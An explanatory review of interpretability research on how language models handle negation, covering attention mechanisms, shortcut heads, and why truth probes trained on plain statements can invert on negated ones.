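Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and, for most steps, in Mistral-7B. In Llama it begins in the earliest layers, where attention copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian", which is possible because "not" comes first. By layer 4, a simple classifier could identify negated prompts almost perfectly from the activation at that position.

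The information must then reach the last token, where the model predicts the next word. To find out which layers carry it there, the researchers restricted attention in a few layers at a time, so that the last token could attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which holds no useful information. Restricting attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Replacing the attention output with the output from the affirmative prompt pointed to the same layers.

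The main evidence for construction comes from the output of this attention. A method called the logit lens converts an intermediate vector into scores for words, as if it were the model's final output. It showed that the attention output promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. Zhou and colleagues had another language model check the ten most promoted words in each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one word related to the negated concept in over 80% of prompts. Among the most suppressed words, it found one related to the original concept in over 30% of prompts. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14.

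The researchers conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction is the more prominent. The examples are persuasive, but the percentages are rough. A prompt counts if just one of 90 words matches, and far more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "Asia", so construction may simply be easier to find.

In later layers, components called MLPs, which process each token separately, turn the constructed vector into particular answers. Zhou and colleagues split the MLP outputs into features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation as the sum of a few learned directions. In a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The evidence is weakest for this last step, because the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found such features in only eight.

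### Why "frog" often wins anyway

Attention in somewhat later layers works against this. Around layer 17 of Llama, some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) promote the answer that would be right without the "not". Zhou and colleagues call them shortcut heads, because they seem to rely on which words usually occur together. Cutting off attention at the last token from layer 17 onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models improved by 8 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its usual level by that depth, so the later attention contributed little to it.

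The 67.8% accuracy is for the best starting layer, which was chosen on the same prompts used to measure accuracy. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut heads are only part of the problem. Removing the late layers altogether gave only 53.6%, probably because this also removes the MLPs that turn "not an amphibian" into an answer.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on questions from six existing datasets, adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should name something else when "not" is added. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had originally got right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of these cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet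 5 in 40%. When the answer did change, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

The researchers examined the mechanism mostly in Gemma 3-12B-IT, a Google model, and it partly matches the account of Zhou and colleagues. Information from "not" goes first to words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and from there to the last token, in layers 22 to 25. Very little travels directly from "not" to the last token. At the last token, the information shifts the activation in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of the cases that Gemma had handled correctly.

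The subtraction was much less effective in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had no effect at layer 24 and its largest effect at layer 13. That is next to layer 14, where Zhou and colleagues found the important attention in the base version.

After the shift, three things change in Gemma:

- Heads that retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain".
- Other heads attend more to the words that specify the kind of answer, which keeps the answer a city.
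- A small set of MLP neurons favours particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

These neurons tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. This is more like falling back on a default city than building a representation of "not the capital of Spain". It also explains why the model is especially likely to repeat the answer it should avoid when that answer is the default.

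The balance between promotion and suppression also looks different here. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the effect of negation on 256 of these neurons, the log-probability of the original answer, "Madrid", fell by 8.3, and that of the alternative fell by 1.1. The neurons changed the ranking mainly by suppressing "Madrid". The tasks may explain why this differs from Zhou and colleagues' result. A model can construct a natural category for "not a gas", but "not the capital of Spain" excludes only one city and leaves thousands of others.

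Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to separate heads that promote the shortcut answer, while Yoon and colleagues argue that the correction is too weak, since the same changes appear in failed cases but are smaller. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, and from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the neurons' changes overturned about 41% of Gemma's repeated answers. The explanations are compatible, since a weak correction and a strong shortcut would both leave "Madrid" as the top answer.

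It is less clear why the correction falls short. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, which suggests that they retrieve some answers too strongly to overturn. But Yoon and colleagues found that the retrieval heads supported the original answer no more strongly in failures than in successes in any of the four models they examined.

Their attempted fix fits the idea that the models compute the right correction but make it too small. They trained Gemma to amplify the shift that "not" already caused in its logits, and to amplify it more when it had been more confident in the original answer. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from the training dataset, and from 47% to 85% on the other five datasets.

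In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that process negation in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and replaced activations in the negated sentences with those from the affirmative ones. The replacements had the largest effect in a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

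The direction of the effect is hard to interpret, because the study's score counts it as a failure when the target word becomes less likely after "not". But after "The capital of France is not", the probability of "Paris" should drop. The 100% failure rate reported for capital cities therefore probably means that GPT-2 always responded to "not" in the right direction. The location of the effect is more reliable. In all three studies, attention around the middle of the model has a large influence on how negation affects the next word.

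### How well do current models handle negation?

Negation is too common to treat as a special case. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts in which negation appears in over 28% of sentences in books and 27% in conversations.

Two papers from 2023 found that language models handled negation poorly. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong and colleagues reported that larger models were less sensitive to negation. The smallest model in one family, with 125 million parameters, did best, perhaps because larger models memorize more of their training text and repeat it regardless of "not". García-Ferrero and colleagues published *This is not a Dataset*, a large collection of true and false sentences generated from a dictionary database. Models judged the affirmative sentences well but did poorly on the negated ones.

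The trend with size has since reversed on at least some tasks. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) asked models in four languages whether a sentence or its negation followed from a given text. Larger models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families generally handled the negated version better than smaller ones. These models had been trained to follow instructions, which may explain much of the reversal.

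Results for recent models depend heavily on wording. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short logic questions. In one question, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the model has to answer whether it is "incorrect" that he will probably be there. Another version replaces "incorrect" with "not correct", which literally means the same thing.

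| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" (%) | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" (%) | "Yes" answers, first wording (%) | "Yes" answers, second wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 18.1 | 56.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 58.3 |

An accuracy of 17.5% on yes-no questions is too low to come from guessing, so the model must be interpreting the question differently. In ordinary conversation, people ask "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" to seek agreement, and "yes" means that he will. Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity, but it can't fully explain the low score, because people also ask "Is it not probable that ...?" to seek agreement, and average accuracy on that form was 56.5%. The researchers also switched off step-by-step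 reasoning where they could, so the scores are for immediate answers.

A similar doubt applies to "What is not the capital of Spain?", which few people would ask and which a model might treat as a typo. Yoon and colleagues checked their questions for grammar and meaning but deliberately ignored naturalness. But one of their datasets uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which are harder to mistake for typos. GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its original answer in 56% of those cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 49%.

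Most of this research also covers only separate words such as "not". Tan and Blanco collected 214 expressions of negation, 167 of which are words like "unable" that express it with a prefix or suffix. They further trained models to predict whether the next sentence in a text would contain a negation. BERT's accuracy on a set of questions about negated passages rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the training examples used prefixes and suffixes, and to 48.3% when they used single words such as "not". Medical notes contain many words with negating prefixes or suffixes, such as "afebrile" for "no fever". These words have no separate "not" for attention to carry to the concept, so the mechanism described above may not apply to them.

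### What this means for reading activations

A model's wrong answer is weak evidence of what its activations contain. A probe can be right about a negated sentence when the model's answer is wrong, as Laubrock's probes were on negated city statements. The shortcut heads that Zhou and colleagues found are one possible reason for this mismatch.

Finding "not" in a model's activations doesn't show that the model has applied it. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, for example, stored the word but did not apply it to facts, so polarity and the truth of a negated sentence need separate tests.

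The choice of layer probably also matters. In Llama, "not" reaches the concept by layer 4, but the attention that passes on the combined meaning is around layer 14. A probe on an earlier layer may read the claim and the "not" before they are combined, which would fit the shift from t_P to t_G that other researchers have found across layers. A probe on a much later layer may also detect the shortcut answer.

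These layer numbers may not apply exactly to truth probes. All three studies of the mechanism examined the point where a model predicts the next word of an unfinished text or the answer to a question. A truth probe usually reads the end of a complete statement, such as "A frog is not an amphibian." The model has no answer to predict there, and it may use different heads to compute whether the statement is true, or not compute this at all.

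Construction and suppression should also affect a probe differently. If a model represents "not a gas" much as it represents "a solid", the negated sentence resembles an affirmative one, and a probe trained on plain sentences has a fair chance of scoring it correctly. If the model only weakens its representation of "gas", the probe may receive a weaker version of the original claim and score it the same way. "The city of Bokaro is not in China" rules out one country and leaves almost 200 others, so the model has no obvious opposite to construct. Many of the statements researchers use to test truth probes have this form.

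## Do probes trained on plain statements work on negated ones?

Probes trained on plain statements work on negated ones in some models, but in others they rank false negated statements above true ones. Researchers disagree about why. Some think a probe trained only on plain statements may learn something other than truth. Others think weaker models may not represent truth in the same way for plain and negated sentences.

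### A classifier that failed on "doesn't"

The dispute began with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta. Their 6,084 statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. To check that the network had learned more than the facts of one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, where it did fairly well.

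Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this classifier for Meta's 60-layer LLaMA-30B. They added 10,000 statements about capital cities, took activations from three late layers, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. These probes were right 69% to 97% of the time on plain statements about a topic left out of training.

The two philosophers then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent.

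| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after wider training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after wider training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Before the wider training, five of the six results on negated statements were below 50%. A probe that labeled every negated statement false would score about 50%, so that bias can't explain these results. The probes did not ignore "not" completely, though. At layer 56, a probe that scored only the embedded claim, with 82% accuracy, would have been right on about 18% of the negated facts, because negation reverses the correct answer. The actual result was 37%, so the negation affected the scores, but too weakly or too inconsistently to correct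 them.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that such a probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". These all nearly coincide with truth on the plain training statements. A probe that detected the first would give every negated sentence a low score, which doesn't explain accuracies well below 50%. The others are hard to rule out because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up.

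The wider training added the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy rose to between 53% and 63%, which Levinstein and Herrmann found surprisingly poor. The choice of training data may explain part of this. For the test on negated facts, it included 550 negated statements and about 16,000 plain ones, so only about 3% of the examples were negated. Adding the plain versions may not have helped either. If "not" has only a weak effect on a probe's score, training the probe to label "The earth orbits the sun" as true could also raise its score for "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

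### CCS can succeed by detecting "not"

Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, should handle negation better because it learns from pairs of opposite statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA-30B with pairs made of a plain sentence and its negation. Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer, more structured pairs.

The probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always answers 0.5. But they were only 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the lowest possible accuracy for CCS because the evaluation takes the better of the two readings.

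| Layer | Average score, plain sentences | Average score, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes gave nearly every plain sentence a score close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a score close to 0. If a probe did this perfectly, the two scores in each pair would add up to 1, so the consistency loss would be 0. One of the scores would be 0, so the confidence loss would also be 0. Yet the probe would give every plain claim a score of 1, even false ones such as "The sun orbits the earth". At layer 52, the probes learned some other feature, which was no more useful for judging truth.

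Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalizing each half of the pairs separately, subtracting its average activation and dividing by the standard deviation. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but their probes still detected the negation, perhaps because the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 neurons. Subtracting the averages stops a linear probe from separating the two groups by a constant shift, but a network with a hidden layer can use other differences, such as which numbers in the activations tend to rise and fall together. Simpler probes may therefore avoid this shortcut. But accuracy stayed in the same low range across all the variants Levinstein and Herrmann tried, so simpler probes did not solve the problem here.

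Their main objection to CCS would apply even with better preprocessing. The two losses reward any feature that flips between the halves of a pair. Truth flips, because a claim and its denial can't both be true. The presence of "not" also flips, and so does popular opinion, since people who accept a claim usually reject its denial. Levinstein and Herrmann make the point with an equation that holds for any statement x and any property P:

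Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe could score plain sentences by whether the claim is both true and widely believed, and score negated sentences by whether the claim is false or not widely believed. The two scores would always add up to 1. Requiring the scores to obey the other laws of probability would rule out some of the properties a probe could be measuring, but many besides truth would remain.

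Farquhar and colleagues later gave a mathematical version of this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), summarize the proof as showing that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary other probe with the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found in experiments that methods like CCS miss a model's knowledge when truth is not the most prominent feature in the activations.

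The objection shows that a low loss is no evidence that a CCS probe detects truth, but CCS can still find truth in some cases. Marks and Tegmark trained linear CCS probes on pairs such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four". In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish words. Truth was apparently prominent enough in those activations for CCS to find it. But checking the probes' accuracy required labelled statements, which reduces the advantage of training without labels.

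Another check is to replace "not" with a meaningless word. Sadiekh and colleagues did this with 16 models and pairs of harmful and harmless statements, changing "Black people are not inferior" to "Black people are ttt inferior". If a probe only detects an extra word, "ttt" should work as well as "not". In models whose original scores were consistent, the replacement made the scores worse, which suggests that those probes responded to "not" itself. Most of the statements are about prejudice and social values, so the result concerns the distinction between harmful and harmless claims more than factual truth.

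### Simpler statements, same difficulty

Some statements in the early tests were odd or ambiguous, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion". Marks and Tegmark wrote simpler ones from fixed templates, including "The city of [city] is in [country]" and the same sentence with "is not in". Even with these cleaner statements, the direction that separated true from false plain statements at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B was roughly at right angles to the direction for negated ones, so a probe using one direction would get almost no information about the other. The two directions aligned in later layers.

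Probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities did better on other datasets than probes trained on plain ones alone. Most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". So what the probes learned from negated city statements carried over to a different subject. Levinstein and Herrmann had seen much less benefit from negated examples, but their training set consisted almost entirely of plain statements, and they used a different model and later layers.

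Probes can also get statements backwards when there is no "not". *How High Is 0.6?* lists the published accuracies for probes trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". The accuracy was 7% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A words-only classifier scored 0% because it had learned which numbers go with "true", and swapping "larger" for "smaller" reverses the correct label for every pair of numbers.

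The words-only classifier showed the same effect less strongly on cities, scoring 35% on negated statements after training on plain ones. A city or country name that happens to occur more often in true plain statements will tend to occur in false negated ones. A probe accuracy of 35% or 40% on negated city statements could therefore come from wording alone, so it is weak evidence about what the model represents.

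### Is the model to blame?

Bao and colleagues disputed the conclusion that the probes were at fault. They proposed that capable models represent truth consistently across plain and negated statements, and that no probe can make up for a weaker model's failure to do so. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The table shows how many topics the probes passed on. Each row covers a base model, its chat or instruction-tuned version, or both.

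| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Mistral-7B, from a different developer, did about as well as the models with four passes. The type of probe made little difference in any model from the chat version of Llama-2-13B up. Bao and colleagues took this as evidence that the model matters more than the probe.

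The trend supports their view, but the test is very lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counts as a pass. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 on negated statements passes, although it ranks a false statement above a true one in 45% of pairs. Scores unrelated to truth would pass on about half of the topics by luck, so passing on four out of six is weak evidence on its own. Failing on all six is unlikely to be bad luck, and suggests that false negated statements tended to score higher than true ones in Llama-2-7B. Passing on all six suggests real transfer in the largest model, but the count doesn't show how strong it was.

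In the random-weights control, the same four types of probe scored close to chance. That control used only plain statements about animals for both training and testing, so it can't show why probes fail on negated statements either.

The argument from probe types also has a gap, because all four types learned from the same plain statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had objected mainly to the training data, because plain statements can't teach a probe to tell truth apart from properties that coincide with it. If so, all four types could learn the same wrong property. A better test of the two explanations would change the model and the training statements one at a time.

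Laubrock did both with two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, and tested each before and after supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a base model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock trained the probes on either plain or negated city statements and scored them all on negated ones. The AUROC values in this table correspond to the sensitivities Laubrock reports as d′, a measure from signal detection theory.

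| Model | Trained on plain statements, before fine-tuning | Trained on plain statements, after fine-tuning | Trained on negated statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Both sides are partly right. As Bao and colleagues would predict, fine-tuning the model turned an inverted result into a correct one, with the same kind of probe trained on the same statements. This didn't require a larger model, since fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size. But the probe's training data mattered too. The base models already contained the information, and a linear probe could read the truth of negated statements perfectly once it had negated examples to learn from.

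A pass mark of 0.5 does not separate the two fine-tuned models. Both would pass, but the probe on OLMo 2 ranked almost a third of true-false pairs the wrong way round, while the probe on Apertus made almost no errors. Laubrock also departed from the usual method by asking the models whether each statement was true and taking the activation where the answer would begin, instead of at the statement's full stop. The question may have made truth easier to read from the activations.

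The result can also depend on which layer is probed. Poulis and colleagues found that the same kind of probe inverts in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and transfers well in the middle ones. Bao and colleagues chose one layer per model, so a model that failed in their tests might pass at another layer. This also makes it hard to compare their results with the original failure, which Levinstein and Herrmann found in LLaMA-30B. That model is larger than the 13-billion-parameter model that passed on four topics, but it is from an older generation, and Levinstein and Herrmann probed only three of its late layers. Their result could reflect the model's age, the choice of layers, the training data, or all of these.

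For people who use probes, the variation matters more than its cause. Good results on plain statements don't show whether a probe will work on negated ones, even in a model of similar size, so it is sensible to include negated statements in the training data. Bao and colleagues did so in their later experiments, where they used a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to select which of the model's own answers to trivia questions to keep. They kept 80% of the answers, and the share of correct ones rose from 55% to 64%.

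### When an earlier sentence is negated

A denial can also affect the truth of a later sentence that contains no negation. After a note that says "No fever", a probe should give a low score to "The patient has a fever". Schouten and colleagues tested a similar ability in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They placed a premise before a claim, marked the premise as "correct" or "incorrect", and measured how the probe's score for the claim changed.

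One set of texts pairs a premise describing a picture that the model can't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", with a claim such as "The children are wet". The other pairs a premise stating a school science fact, such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", with an answer to a science question. The table gives average scores for a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B. The probe was trained on examples with premises marked "correct".

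| Premise | Pictures, supported claim | Pictures, contradicted claim | Science, supported claim | Science, contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "correct" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Marked "incorrect" | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probe's average score for claims about pictures was 0.51 without a premise and 0.90 with a supporting one. Marking the same premise "incorrect" should have removed the support, but the score fell only to 0.81. The probe responded mostly to the content of the premise and little to the word "incorrect".

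Schouten and colleagues count four kinds of inconsistency:

- A premise made of random letters changes the score.
- A premise about something unrelated changes the score.
- Marking a supporting premise "incorrect" still raises the score above its level with no premise, or marking a contradicting premise "incorrect" still lowers it.
- The score depends on whether the text marks the premise "correct" or "incorrect".

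They divide the size of each error by the normal effect of the premise, so a value of 1 means the error is as large as that effect. For probes trained without premises, random letters often had a value close to 1, meaning they moved the score about as much as relevant information did. Training with premises roughly halved this error in many cases.

The last two errors assume opposite standards for how a model should treat a premise that the text calls incorrect. A model meant to follow the text should stop counting the premise as support, while one meant to rely on its own knowledge should ignore the label and evaluate the premise. If premises affect a probe's scores, the probe must make at least one of these errors, because ignoring the label means still counting the premise as support.

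The sensible behaviour depends on the text. The model has no access to the pictures, so it should rely on the text for information about them. It may well have learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere, so it could reasonably ignore a text that contradicts this. The probe's scores showed the opposite pattern, with the label "incorrect" having little effect for pictures and a large one for science.

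The picture test may make the probe look worse than it is. "Four children are playing in some water" is also incorrect if there are five children, but the children would still be wet. Someone told that the description is incorrect might still guess that it is nearly right. The science texts often contain several premises, all marked "incorrect", which could make the denial easier to notice. Llama-2-7B itself has the same problem in the picture test. The probability it gave to "correct" for supported claims averaged 0.57 after a premise marked "correct" and 0.58 after one marked "incorrect".

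Some evidence suggests that the model uses the directions these probes find. In Llama-2-13B, shifting the activations of a premise towards "false" along one of these directions lowered the scores of claims that the premise supported, by about ten percentage points at most, and raised the scores of claims that it contradicted.

Adding a plain claim after a clinical note and probing that claim therefore needs its own test. The probe must distinguish findings that are denied in the note from findings that are only mentioned. Medical denials are usually more direct than "The statement ... is incorrect", so the results may differ.

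### Which negations have researchers tested?

Apart from the premises marked "incorrect", nearly all of this evidence comes from short English sentences with "not" or "n't", such as "is not in", "does not mean" and "doesn't orbit". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025), which concerns search systems, also covers "no", "none", negative prefixes such as "un-" and "dis-", and implicit negation, which has no negative word or prefix. "The patient denies chest pain" is an example of implicit negation. None of the probe studies above reports separate results for "no", "never", "without" or negative prefixes.

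For prefixes and other languages, the closest evidence comes from probes that detect whether a sentence is negated, rather than whether it is true. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) trained such probes in four languages and several open models. Probes in the middle layers were perfectly accurate, and a probe trained in one language usually worked well in the others. The study also changed activations to reverse the effect of negation, which flipped the model's output in 30 of 44 Chinese examples that used a negative prefix or an antonym. Models may therefore represent some of these forms much as they represent "not". But as with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, detecting a negation doesn't guarantee that the model has applied it to the facts.

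Double negation is harder to test, partly because the correct label can be unclear. Someone who is "not unhappy", for example, may not be happy. The available evidence comes from models' predictions, not from probes. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tested whether models expect a text to refer back to something only if the text has established that it exists. "It is red" makes sense after "Mary has a car" and after "It is not true that Mary doesn't have a car", but not after "Mary doesn't have a car". All the models preferred the plain version to the single negation, but three struggled to prefer the double negation to the single one. The researchers suggest that the models may find such complicated sentences improbable. Adding "in fact" to the continuation helped with double negation but also made every model prefer the single negation to the plain sentence, so the models were responding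 at least partly to typical wording.

The studies also cover a narrow range of models. Probing requires access to activations, so they use open models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. The results may not hold for today's much more capable closed models.

The gap in wording is especially large in medicine, because most of the denials NegEx found in its original test used "no", "without" or "no evidence of", and few used "not".

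## Why do probes fail on negation, and what repairs them?

A probe trained on plain statements can score false negated statements above true ones at one layer of a model, then rank them correctly a few layers later. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trace the failures to a second truth direction. In the models they studied, true and false statements separate along two directions, one that works the same way with and without "not" and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Training on plain statements alone does not favour either direction, so the probe ends up using both.

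### What t_G and t_P stand for

The direction that stays the same is the general truth direction, t_G, and the one that reverses is the polarity-dependent truth direction, t_P. We can write the account as a formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation at the full stop is then roughly

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

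where μ is the average activation. The table works out the signs for four sentences.

| Sentence | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Truth times polarity (τp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both sentences about Italy. It gives the truth of the embedded claim, whether or not the sentence negates it. So t_G codes the truth of the whole sentence, while t_P codes the truth of the embedded claim. The two always agree on plain statements.

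t_P separates true from false statements very well among both affirmative and negated statements, but with opposite signs. Some papers call it "the polarity direction", which is misleading. A direction for polarity alone would follow the third column. It would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" the same score, so it couldn't separate true from false statements of either kind.

Finding the two directions requires labelled affirmative and negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* subtracts the average activation of false affirmative statements from that of true ones to get a truth direction for affirmative statements, t_A, and does the same with negated statements to get t_N. According to the formula, t_A is proportional to t_G + t_P and t_N to t_G − t_P, so their sum points along t_G and their difference along t_P. Bürger and colleagues use least squares, choosing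 the two vectors that minimize the formula's total squared error. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, this gives the same directions as the averages.

They found the pattern in LLaMA3-8B (base and instruction-tuned), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, which is why they call truth universal in their title.

### When does a probe invert?

Suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths a and b. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements then points along t_G + t_P. Leaving out the average activation, which is the same for every statement, a true affirmative statement scores

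(t_G + t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = a² + b²,

and a true negated statement scores

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = a² − b².

The cross terms vanish because the directions are at right angles. False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. The probe therefore always works on affirmative statements. It ranks negated ones correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, ranks them backwards if t_P is longer, and does no better than chance if the two are equally long.

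Poulis and colleagues measured the strength of both directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They calculated the share of truth-related variance (the variation in activations that is associated with the truth labels) along each direction in each layer. Variance grows with the square of length, so the shares can stand in for a² and b².

| Layer | t_G (a²) | t_P (b²) | Affirmative score (a² + b²) | Negated score (a² − b²) | Expected on negated statements |
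|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.28 | Inversion |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0 | Chance |
| 16 | Larger | Smaller | Positive | Positive | Transfer |

The probes' behavior largely matched the arithmetic. The almost complete inversion in probes trained on plain city statements lasted from layer 4 to layer 10, after which the probes transferred well in the middle layers.

A negated score of −0.28 can produce such a complete reversal because AUROC depends on the gap between true and false statements relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose the activations scatter equally in every direction, and the gap for affirmative statements is six standard deviations. The gap for negated statements is then −0.28/0.48 times as large, or −3.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.007. When the facts are easy for the model, t_P needs only a moderate lead to make the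 probe score the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair.

This model is a simplification, because the two directions together explain only 48% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and the arithmetic ignores the rest. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* provides data to check it against. The paper reports a cosine of −0.415 between t_A and t_N in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. In the simplified model, the cosine equals (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), so t_P would hold about 71% of the combined strength. An axis fitted to affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. With equal scatter in all directions, the arithmetic predicts about 0.19 for negated statements, so it correctly predicts the inversion but understates it.

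The two directions also help settle the dispute between Levinstein and Herrmann, who blamed the probes' training, and Bao and colleagues, who blamed the models. A probe inverts when it was trained only on plain statements and t_P is stronger than t_G in the activations it reads. Adding negated training examples removes the first condition, and using a different model or layer may remove the second.

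For their test, Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements separated most clearly, which was layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for the instruction-tuned version. Both layers are close to the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, which may be why these models passed on only four of the six topics.

### A stage in the computation

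Bürger and colleagues had also looked at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition between layers rather than a lasting property of how the model represents truth. In the early layers t_P dominates, but by layer 16 t_G has overtaken it and t_P is fading. Probes from different early layers also point in different directions, while those from later layers resemble each other, with a sharp transition in between.

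The timing fits the account of negation in the base version of this model, where attention passes on the combined meaning around layer 14.

The early probes separate true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly. None of these statements contain "not", so the probes can't be separating them by polarity. They must be using some information that links, for example, Paris to France, which could be a recalled fact or just a strong association between the two words. Poulis and colleagues therefore understate what the early probes capture when they describe it as "surface features" such as polarity.

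Poulis and colleagues make a good case for this transition in the model they studied most closely, but smaller or less trained models may make it later or never complete it. For those models, "stage" may be too optimistic a word. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P was still ahead at layer 14 of 28, the layer where affirmative truth was easiest to read. Laubrock's probes on two base models also inverted, and further training changed that.

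A dominant t_P can also mislead methods that work without labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* took pairs of true and false sentences, some affirmative and some negated, and found the direction along which the sentences in each pair differed most, without using which one was true. This direction was close to t_P (cosine 0.959) but not to t_G (0.157). Treating the strongest contrast as truth would therefore have picked out the truth of the embedded claim rather than of the whole sentence.

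### Could the probe be reading how likely the text is?

Another possible explanation for inversion is that probes track how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.63 between probability and truth on negated city statements, which makes this plausible. "Paris is not in France" contains two names that often occur together, so the model gives it a higher probability than its falsehood would suggest. A probe that measured probability would do well on plain statements and rank negated ones backwards.

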